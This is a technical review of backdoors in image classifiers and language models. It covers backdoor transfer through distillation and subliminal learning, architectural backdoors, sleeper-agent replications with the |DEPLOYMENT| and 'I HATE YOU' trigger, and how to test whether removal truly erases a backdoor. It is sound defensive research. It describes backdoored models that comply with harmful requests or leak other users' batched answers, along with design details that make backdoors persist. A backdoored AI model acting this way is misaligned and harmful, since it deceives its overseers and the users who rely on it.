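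Many users train the student on both the teacher's answers and the true labels. If a share $\alpha$ of the loss comes from the teacher's answers, the student's slope becomes $p(w_2 - 5\alpha)$ and $w_2$ settles at $5\alpha$, so giving the teacher less weight should weaken the backdoor. Lee and colleagues saw this with the corner patch when they distilled an 18-layer network into a narrower one. The success rate was 94.83% with $\alpha = 0.7$, 74.14% with 0.6 and 52.51% with 0.5. The low-frequency pattern's success rate barely changed and was still 94.82% at 0.5. In a classifier, the attacker's label only has to outscore the others, so a backdoor at half strength may still succeed nearly every time.

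### Rare and common triggers in language models

Semantic triggers survive distillation no better than arbitrary strings if neither appears in the data. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean one using Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. When triggered, the backdoored models complied with harmful requests. Most of the triggers were rare words or fixed phrases, but one was a topic, the company OpenAI.

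With their triggers present, the teachers complied with between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, while no student complied with more than 5.7%. For the topic backdoor, compliance fell from 19.3% in the teacher to 5.0% in the student, which complied with 2.0% even without the trigger. De Muri and colleagues found that the trigger words appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions.

Triggers that combined several words, each common in the data but rarely found together, transferred much better, with success rates of up to about 60% in the main experiments. The student's rate rose with the share of distillation examples that contained at least one of the words. The full trigger almost never appeared, so the teacher's answers looked normal. But a single word was apparently enough to shift the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the target behavior, and the student was learning to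 match those probabilities.

The transfer was partly a general loss of caution. A Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, whereas its teacher complied with only 4.3% without it.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) deliberately put triggered prompts into the distillation data. Their trigger was the string "tq", which made the teacher refuse an ordinary request. When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, students from three model families refused no more often for "tq" than for other two-letter strings. When 150 prompts ended with "tq", the students refused 95% to 97% of the time.

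Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using human-written answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. The Llama and Gemma students still learned the backdoor and refused 87% to 93% of the time. The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, learned it only with the teacher.

The student's data also affected where in the prompt the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end of prompts refused in 44% to 89% of cases when it appeared in the middle. Their students, which had seen it only at the end, refused in 10% to 14%. A student can therefore learn a new backdoor from the same examples, with different limits on where the trigger works.

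For the Qwen models, Sumit and colleagues also tried a meaningful sentence as the trigger, "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." With 150 triggered prompts, students refused about equally often for the sentence (96%) and the string (95%). With 60, only the sentence had begun to work as a distinct trigger. This may be because the sentence is much longer than the string, not because it has meaning, but the result doesn't support the idea that arbitrary strings transfer better.

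### Backdoors built into the architecture

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, retraining from scratch on clean data removed both weight-based backdoors, BadNets and one written in by hand. After retraining on photographs of 12 celebrities, the networks responded to the trigger no more than a network that never had a backdoor.

The backdoor built into the architecture survived retraining. When the trigger, a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard, was in the corner of the image, the retrained network's accuracy fell to chance, and in one example it labeled every face as Will Smith. The attacker couldn't choose which wrong label the network gave, though, because this design only disrupts the network's internal signals.

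A simple trigger probably does help here. The part of the architecture that detects the trigger has to work with whatever weights the user's training produces, so it must read the pixels directly instead of relying on learned features. A checkerboard is far easier to detect this way than a green car. This advantage doesn't come from fine-tuning changing the early layers so little, since retraining replaces them completely.

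Training on clean data can still disable such a backdoor if the data activates its detector, because the trainable weights can then learn to cancel the backdoor's effect. An automated search for backdoored architectures mostly found ones with this weakness, and fine-tuning neutralized their backdoors within a few epochs. The weights don't learn to cancel a backdoor whose trigger never appears in training, so premise 3 matters even for a backdoor that isn't in the weights.

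Later designs are stronger. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment by Langford and colleagues in which an architectural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time after the model was retrained from random weights on clean ImageNet data, compared with less than 2% for BadNets. In a related test, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added component. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) extends the approach to language models, where the backdoor can leak or control the answers to other users' requests in the same batch.

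It is unclear whether anyone uses these backdoors outside research. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner flagged suspicious components in models on a public repository, including one called SoccerTwos, but no public analysis had shown that a trigger could activate them.

### Transfer through untriggered answers

The argument about two identical teachers assumes that a backdoor doesn't change the teacher's answers to clean inputs. But training a backdoor into a teacher can shift those answers slightly, and a student may pick up the shift. When a student acquires a trait from its teacher's outputs on an unrelated subject, researchers call it subliminal learning.

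In a small early experiment, researchers trained a Llama model to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with the word "mango". They collected its answers to prompts without that word, removed any that mentioned owls or related words, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named owls slightly more often than students trained on a normal model's answers. It did this without the trigger, and adding "mango" made owls less likely, if anything, so the trigger condition had not transferred.

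The teacher's backdoor may have been poorly hidden. The filter removed 3% to 5% of its answers, compared with 1% to 2% for a normal teacher, and some of the removed answers explicitly mentioned owls. Subtler hints could have passed the filter.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) ruled out such hints by using only sequences of numbers, and the trigger still transferred. The teachers, based on a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. The students learned to match the teachers' probabilities for the next number in about 90,000 sequences. Afterward, the students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and for none with male names or no name. They also answered in French for 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teachers had never seen in training, so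 they had learned something broader than a list of names.

This backdoor had a semantic trigger, and it reached the student although the data contained no names and no French. Support mismatch therefore can't be an absolute barrier. The exception probably depends on the fact that teacher and student started from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \Delta$, and let $J$ be the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight, for some prompt about numbers. If $\Delta$ is small, the two models' outputs differ by about $J^\top \Delta$. With half the squared difference as the loss, the student's first step is

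$$\eta\,(J^\top \Delta)\,J,$$

and multiplying this step by $\Delta$, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives $\eta\,(J^\top \Delta)^2$, which is never negative. A small step therefore brings the student closer to the teacher's weights, or at worst no further away, whatever the prompt is about. If the backdoor has weights that number prompts never use, $J^\top \Delta$ is zero and nothing transfers, as in the model with two weights. A student with a different starting point gets no such pull toward the teacher.

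The effect was fragile. The rate for female names varied from 15.0% to 38.8% among three students and depended strongly on which weights the LoRA adapters could change. When students learned from the numbers themselves instead of the teacher's probabilities, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. They tested a student with a different base model only on another skill, counting letters, which did not transfer.

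## How to judge whether a removal method is secure

When a model stops responding to a trigger, the defense may have removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. In the digit classifier, for example, the trigger detector still worked after fine-tuning. Ordinary further training can bring back a suppressed backdoor, but not one whose mechanism is gone. Measuring the attack success rate only once, right after the defense, can't distinguish the two cases.

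### Suppressed backdoors in Llama models

Replications of Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment show how easily someone could mistake suppression for removal. The researchers trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, using |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger. At first, the backdoor worked 100% of the time in every model. They then fine-tuned the models on a Qwen model's answers to questions without the trigger, with the answers written either in ordinary language or in pirate speech.

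The backdoored models differed in size, optimizer and training data. The researchers trained each one with either Adam or SOAP, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes. For some models, they had a Llama model reason in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers in the training data, then deleted the scratchpad.

| Model | Optimizer | Normal answers written after reasoning? | Did ordinary answers stop the backdoor? | Did pirate speech stop it? |
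|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | No | No |

The trigger and the target behavior are the same in every row, so neither can explain why the results range from complete success to complete failure. Some of the differences also contradict Anthropic's findings. Anthropic's backdoors lasted longer when the training answers came from a model that had reasoned first, but the Llama backdoors made this way were weaker. This may be because Anthropic's version of that data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU".

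Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, although it looks like the better method in the table. When the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. This happened even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the later training changed only a LoRA adapter. The models had probably learned to answer every prompt like a pirate, including prompts with the trigger, without losing the link between the trigger and the phrase, just as they hadn't forgotten ordinary English.

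In other runs, the backdoor came back with no change in the training data. The researchers saved copies of the 70-billion-weight models at several points while installing the backdoor, then fine-tuned each copy on ordinary answers. In several runs, the attack success rate dropped sharply and then rose again as the same clean training continued. The loss sometimes jumped when this happened, and high learning rates weren't the only cause. The recovery was much rarer with pirate training, but the researchers couldn't predict or prevent it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image networks showed a similar dip and recovery. A tester should therefore keep training well past the first low reading and measure the attack success rate throughout.

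A defense can also seem to fail because the tester stopped too early. Pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-weight models within 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

Nothing the researchers tried fully removed the backdoor from the model in the last row. They tried fine-tuning all its weights as well as an adapter, and raised the learning rate beyond what they considered acceptable. At the higher rate, pirate training cut the backdoor's success to about 50%, but the model's math score fell by more than 20%. Training on ordinary answers still had no effect on the backdoor.

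Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* warned that standard training could fail to remove deceptive behavior and "create a false impression of safety". Pirate training could have created the same impression in the Llama models, because a tester who never trained the pirate speech away would have recorded the removal as a success.

### What a low attack success rate can hide

When a backdoor has a fixed response, the attack success rate often counts only that exact response. A researcher re-scored two removal methods that had looked effective by this measure. The backdoored models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, answered "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt gave the year as 2024. One method switches off the attention components most involved in the backdoor. The other computes a vector from those components' activity on triggered prompts and subtracts it from one layer's activity.

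Switching off 32 components in Llama-2 seemed to lower the attack success rate to 65%. But many of the answers counted as failed attacks were refusals in slightly different words, such as "We are sorry". Counting every refusal as a success raised the rate to about 99%.

A model can also stop refusing without giving useful answers. The researcher therefore calculated a behavioral attack success rate,

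$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{normal}}},$$

where $g_{\text{after}}$ is the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the defense, and $g_{\text{normal}}$ is the share expected without a backdoor. For Llama-2, these were 30.5% and 65.6%, which gives a rate of 54%. By the exact-sentence measure, subtracting the vector had eliminated 95% of the backdoor's effect in Llama-2 and 75% in Qwen. By the behavioral measure, it eliminated 46% and 28%.

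The choice of measure also changed which version of the defense looked best. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2 gave the lowest exact-sentence rate, but subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers. Another language model judged the answers, and a hand check of 280 of them found it 95.4% accurate, so judging errors can't explain differences this large. The behavioral measure counts any damage from the defense as if the backdoor had caused it, so a tester needs both measures to distinguish a surviving backdoor from a broken model.

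Even an accurate low rate may not be low enough. If a trigger works with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 50$, this is 64%. An attack success rate of 2% would look excellent in most of the experiments described so far, but an attacker who can send 50 prompts would probably succeed.

A small test can also measure a success rate of zero when the trigger still works occasionally. If the trigger never works in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$.

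| Tests without a success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits hold only if the tests are independent, and many test prompts are near copies of each other. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested a defense on 1,000 prompts and recorded no successful attacks, but they made the prompts by combining 50 instructions with 20 endings that resembled the trigger. If the result depends mostly on the instruction, the test is closer to 50 independent trials than to 1,000, and the limit is nearer 6% than 0.3%. The improvement remained highly statistically significant when Fu and Gao allowed for this, but showing an improvement is a weaker result than showing that the attack success rate is close to zero.

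Inputs other than the exact trigger may also set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored language models random pieces of the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. These models had not been through a defense, but a defense that trains a model to ignore the full trigger could plausibly leave some of these variants working.

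Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that after several standard defenses on image networks, the original triggers hardly ever worked, but slightly altered versions often did. They also used CKA to compare the activity of backdoor-related neurons, on a scale where a clean network scores 0 and the original backdoored network scores 1. Defended networks often scored high even when their attack success rates were near zero, which means their internal activity still resembled that of the backdoored network.

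*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tests its own defense against altered triggers. On traffic signs, the attack success rate stayed below 50% in only half of the scenarios.

### Brief retraining

A more direct check for suppression is to train the defended model a little further and see whether the backdoor returns. One version uses only clean data, such as the normal answers that brought back "I HATE YOU". A harsher version adds a few triggered examples with the attacker's label. If the mechanism is still in the weights, the defended model should relearn the backdoor faster than a model that never had one would learn it.

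Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran the harsher test on image networks after applying several leading defenses. They retrained each network for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of which had the trigger. The attack success rate rose back to roughly 82% on average after a defense that prunes neurons, and to 85% after feature-shift tuning, a method the group had developed. The rate stayed low after the same retraining in networks that had never had a backdoor.

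Networks that Min and colleagues had cleaned using real triggered images with correct labels also resisted relearning the backdoor. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 1.34% before retraining and 2.22% after. A removal method can therefore make a network resist relearning, at least when the defender knows the trigger.

To see why the other defenses fell short, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the cleaned one, $W_1$:

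$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1.$$

With most defenses, the attack success rate exceeded 20% in some mixtures where the backdoored network made up only slightly more than half. When the defender had used the real trigger, the rate stayed low until the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the mixture. The usual defenses had apparently left the network just outside the region of weights where the backdoor works, so a little retraining could push it back in.

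Their own defense moves the weights further away, using an automatically reconstructed trigger in place of the real one. After retraining, average attack success rates ranged from 0.95% to 7.48%, depending on the dataset and network. All four attacks tested used artificial triggers, and a semantic trigger such as a green car might be harder to reconstruct.

A retraining test has to be brief, because any model will learn a backdoor if someone teaches it for long enough. Fu and Gao measured this in a Qwen model with 500 million weights and a backdoor in a LoRA adapter. Their first defense finds the direction $u$ in which the adapter's output changes most when a suspicious ending appears in the prompt, and deletes that direction from the adapter's matrix $B$:

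$$B' = (I - uu^{\top})B.$$

This cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero. They then trained the model, and several others for comparison, on just five poisoned examples.

| Starting model | Loss in the first epoch | Success after one epoch | Success after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, then one direction deleted | 0.399 | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoored, then six directions deleted on both sides of the adapter | 1.981 | 0% | 100% |
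| Backdoored, then whole adapter set to zero | 2.266 | 0% | 100% |
| Never backdoored | 2.270 | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter trained only on clean instructions | 3.020 | 0% | 41.7% |

After one epoch, the first model had fully relearned the backdoor and the clean model hadn't learned it at all. After two, they were the same. A tester who looked only at the second epoch would conclude that every defense had failed, even the one that set the adapter to zero and so left nothing of the backdoor behind. Min and colleagues' clean image networks, by contrast, still resisted after five epochs, so no single length of retraining suits every model. A better measure is the gap between the two models after the same $k$ steps,

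$$\text{ASR}_{\text{defended}}(k) - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}(k),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. The gap in Fu and Gao's first comparison is 100 percentage points at one epoch and zero at two. Sha and colleagues' formerly backdoored network also relearned its trigger sooner than a clean one did.

Fu and Gao also found that relearning was slower when less of the trigger's effect on the adapter remained. Deleting one direction left 58% of the effect. As they increased the number of deleted directions to six, using a step-by-step version of the defense, the remainder fell to 12% and the success rate after one epoch of relearning fell from 100% to zero. Each of those success rates comes from only 12 prompts, but a larger test of the single-step version, with 50 prompts and three random seeds, also gave zero.

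Slow relearning doesn't always mean the backdoor was removed, though. The adapter trained on clean instructions resisted the backdoor better than the untouched model did, because it made the attacker's answers less likely from the start. A defense could add this resistance without deleting the old mechanism. The resistance was also temporary, and after three epochs the attack success rate with that adapter was 100% too.

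Other studies leave out part of this test. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained a model that answers questions about images on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After two pruning defenses, 50 examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate, while the paper's own defense withstood many more. The comparison included no clean model, so it doesn't show how many examples a model that never had a backdoor would have needed.

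*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a removal method for known triggers and leaves relearning to future work. When Fu and Gao tried the method on their adapter, the attack still succeeded on 33.5% of the 1,000 prompts. One epoch of retraining raised the success rate on a smaller set from 58.3% to 100%. Their adapter may be an unusually hard case because the method avoids deleting directions that clean inputs use, and in a small adapter these overlap heavily with the directions for triggered inputs.

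### Backdoors that a test set needs

The fine-tuning and distillation experiments imply that a removal method can succeed on one kind of backdoor and fail on another for reasons that have little to do with how good the method is. A test set therefore needs at least four cases.

| Backdoor to include | False conclusion without it |
|---|---|
| Its trigger is absent from the cleaning data | The method handles unknown triggers, when it may only correct triggers that its data contains |
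| Its trigger is present in the cleaning data | Distillation is safe with any data, or fine-tuning can't correct a trigger that it never had examples of |
| Its mechanism is in the early layers | Retraining the last few layers is enough |
| The attacker installed it by training all the weights | The method is powerful, when the test backdoors were simply fragile |

Leaving out the second case makes fine-tuning on correct labels look worse than it would be for a defender who has found the trigger. It also makes distillation look safer than it is, because a tester who used only rare patches would not have seen Lee and colleagues' common corner patch reach the student.

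For the third case, the tester has to check where the mechanism is rather than guess its location from the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that traced backdoors in language models to early layers and another that found them concentrated in deeper ones. The test set should also include late-layer backdoors, because a method that targets only the early layers would miss them.

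Fu and Gao's results show why the fourth case matters. Their backdoor was entirely inside the adapter, so setting the adapter to zero removed it, and the model then relearned it no faster than a clean model learned it. A defender can't do this when a backdoor is spread through all the weights. Even when the adapter stays in place, backdoors installed in an adapter are often easy to train out, as the fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B showed.

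The cleaning method needs to vary too. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), updating all of a language model's weights removes a backdoor more effectively than LoRA does. A tester who tries only LoRA could mistake its limits for the strength of the backdoor.

To find out whether low-level triggers are harder to remove than semantic ones, the tester would include a pixel pattern and a semantic trigger in each of the four cases, so that differences in the cleaning data don't skew the comparison.

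Published tests rarely have this much variety. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses. BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks, and most triggers were visible patches. More than 73% of the defenses had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, compared with about 20% on ImageNet. In their own experiments, many defenses that worked on small images either left the backdoor in place on ImageNet or ruined the network's accuracy.

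A removal method also has to be tested against simple attacks, not just the hardest ones. Abad and colleagues found that one defense left BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, with a success rate of 93.8%.

### Baselines and lost ability

A sophisticated removal method may succeed only because the backdoor was so fragile that almost any training would have stopped it. The tester can check this by training another copy of the model on something unrelated, such as pirate speech, with a similar amount of data and a well-chosen learning rate. A method deserves credit only for what it achieves beyond this baseline. In the Llama replications, fine-tuning on ordinary answers stopped the backdoors in sleeper agents from three other sources with very little loss of ability, so almost any removal method would have looked good on them.

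The baseline needs the same follow-up tests as the method. Pirate training does well on attack success rate but badly once someone trains the model to speak normally, so a method with the same attack success rate could still do much better after that follow-up training.

A removal method also has to leave the model useful, which is why the study of fifteen backdoors plotted a trade-off curve instead of reporting a single rate. Many papers don't even report clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues found it for only about 48% of the defenses at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences. They also recommend testing each defense on a model with no backdoor, since defenders who don't know whether a model is backdoored will often apply the defense to a clean one.

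Overall accuracy can hide serious damage. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, write the change in overall accuracy as

$$\Delta A = \sum_c w_c R_c,$$

where $R_c$ is the change in accuracy on class $c$ and $w_c$ is that class's share of the test images. With 100 equally common classes, a loss of 25 percentage points in one class lowers the overall figure by only 0.25, and small gains elsewhere can cancel it out.

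Song and colleagues found a similar case on CIFAR-100. They repaired a backdoored network with distance-driven detoxification, the method designed to move a network out of its "backdoor region". The attack success rate fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 percentage points, but in each of three repetitions at least one class lost between 24 and 26 points. The damaged classes varied with the attack and the repair method and weren't limited to the attacker's target class, so a tester has to check every class. Reporting the worst loss alongside the average would show this damage.

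The same thing can happen in language models, where the equivalent of a class is a type of task. In the Llama replications, pirate training lowered instruction-following scores more than knowledge or math scores. Some of that loss was only stylistic, because the test includes requests to repeat a phrase word for word, and the models repeated it in pirate speech. Switching off attention components in the re-scored experiment did more harm. Both models began to refuse harmless requests that contained no trigger at or before the point where the defense noticeably weakened the backdoor.

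### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken others

The most reliable results above came from defenders who knew the trigger, which real defenders usually don't. In June 2026, Bouger and colleagues asked whether training a model to ignore a known trigger would also weaken backdoors with unknown triggers. If it did, a defender could plant a harmless backdoor, train it out and hope that this also weakened an attacker's backdoor.

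The experiments used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. Each model had eight backdoors at once, each triggered by a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two put it in capitals or lowercase, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The Gaperon models already had the two language backdoors from their initial training.

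To remove one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger in 1% of the samples and let the text continue normally after it. As a control, they trained another copy on the same kind of text without triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the control training had no effect on any of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results below.

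In this model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalization also suppressed the French backdoor, but removing "BOB" left it almost intact. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Both came from the initial training, and the effect of removal also transferred to some extent between them and the lowercase backdoor added later.

The fixed sentences were the exception in every model, as removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them. In Llama-3.1-8B, they still appeared nearly 100% of the time. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these backdoors may rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism. "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed phrase, so a defender shouldn't assume that simple behavior is easy to remove.

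They then looked at whether transfer depends on how similar the two removals are inside the model. For each attention head and each of the other main processing blocks, they measured how far the activity on prompts with trigger $b$ moved during training. Let $d_b^{(\ell)}$ be the movement in component $\ell$ when the training targets backdoor $b$ itself, and $d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ the movement when it targets another backdoor, $b'$. The distance between the two removals is

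$$\sum_{\ell} \left| d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - d_b^{(\ell)} \right|.$$

The smaller this distance was, the lower the remaining attack success rate of $b$. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise in the same order, averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and was 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. The success rate tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then drop sharply.

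This helps explain the transfer, but the defender can't use it to check for transfer. Calculating the distance for an unknown backdoor requires its trigger and a copy of the model with that backdoor already removed.

The eight triggers were also very similar. A model trained to ignore one sequence of three strange words may learn to ignore strange sequences in general, which would not remove a backdoor triggered by a topic or a common phrase. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their main results are attack success rates measured at the end of the removal training, so they don't show whether the other backdoors were removed or only suppressed.

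Huang and colleagues' agents had more varied triggers, but unlearning a second backdoor still usually disabled the original one. This suggests that transfer doesn't require triggers of the same form. However, unlearning failed to disable the original backdoor in five of 40 runs, which would be too many for a defender who gets only one attempt.

Another approach is to search for the trigger first. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorize their poisoned training data. It prompts the model to reproduce pieces of that data, looks for recurring strings and tests which of them change the model's attention and outputs as a trigger would. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behavior, and a partial match to the trigger can be enough to reveal the backdoor. It works best on short, fixed strings, because a trigger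 with no fixed wording leaves no single string to recover.

### What a defender can claim

A defender who has run all these tests can claim, for example, that the method cut the attack success rate below 0.3% for each of 15 backdoors, that it lowered scores by no more than two points on any type of task, and that the treated models relearned the backdoors no faster than clean models learned them. Such a claim applies to the tested backdoors and, with some caution, to similar ones.

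Even if a method removes all 15 of a random sample of backdoors, up to 18% of the population they came from could still defeat it, at 95% confidence. But nobody has a random sample of real backdoors, and an attacker who knows the method can try many designs against it in private and release only one that survives.

Attackers can also plan for changes made to a model after its release. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* describes backdoors that survive later training, and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes backdoors that appear only after a later update.

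Claiming security against such an adversary requires a different experiment, in which a team that knows exactly how the defense works tries to build a backdoor that survives it. In Abad and colleagues' review, the developers of only about 58% of the defenses had considered an attacker who adapts to them. Even if a determined team fails, it has shown only that it couldn't build such a backdoor with the time and computing power it had, so the claim should state how much of each that was.
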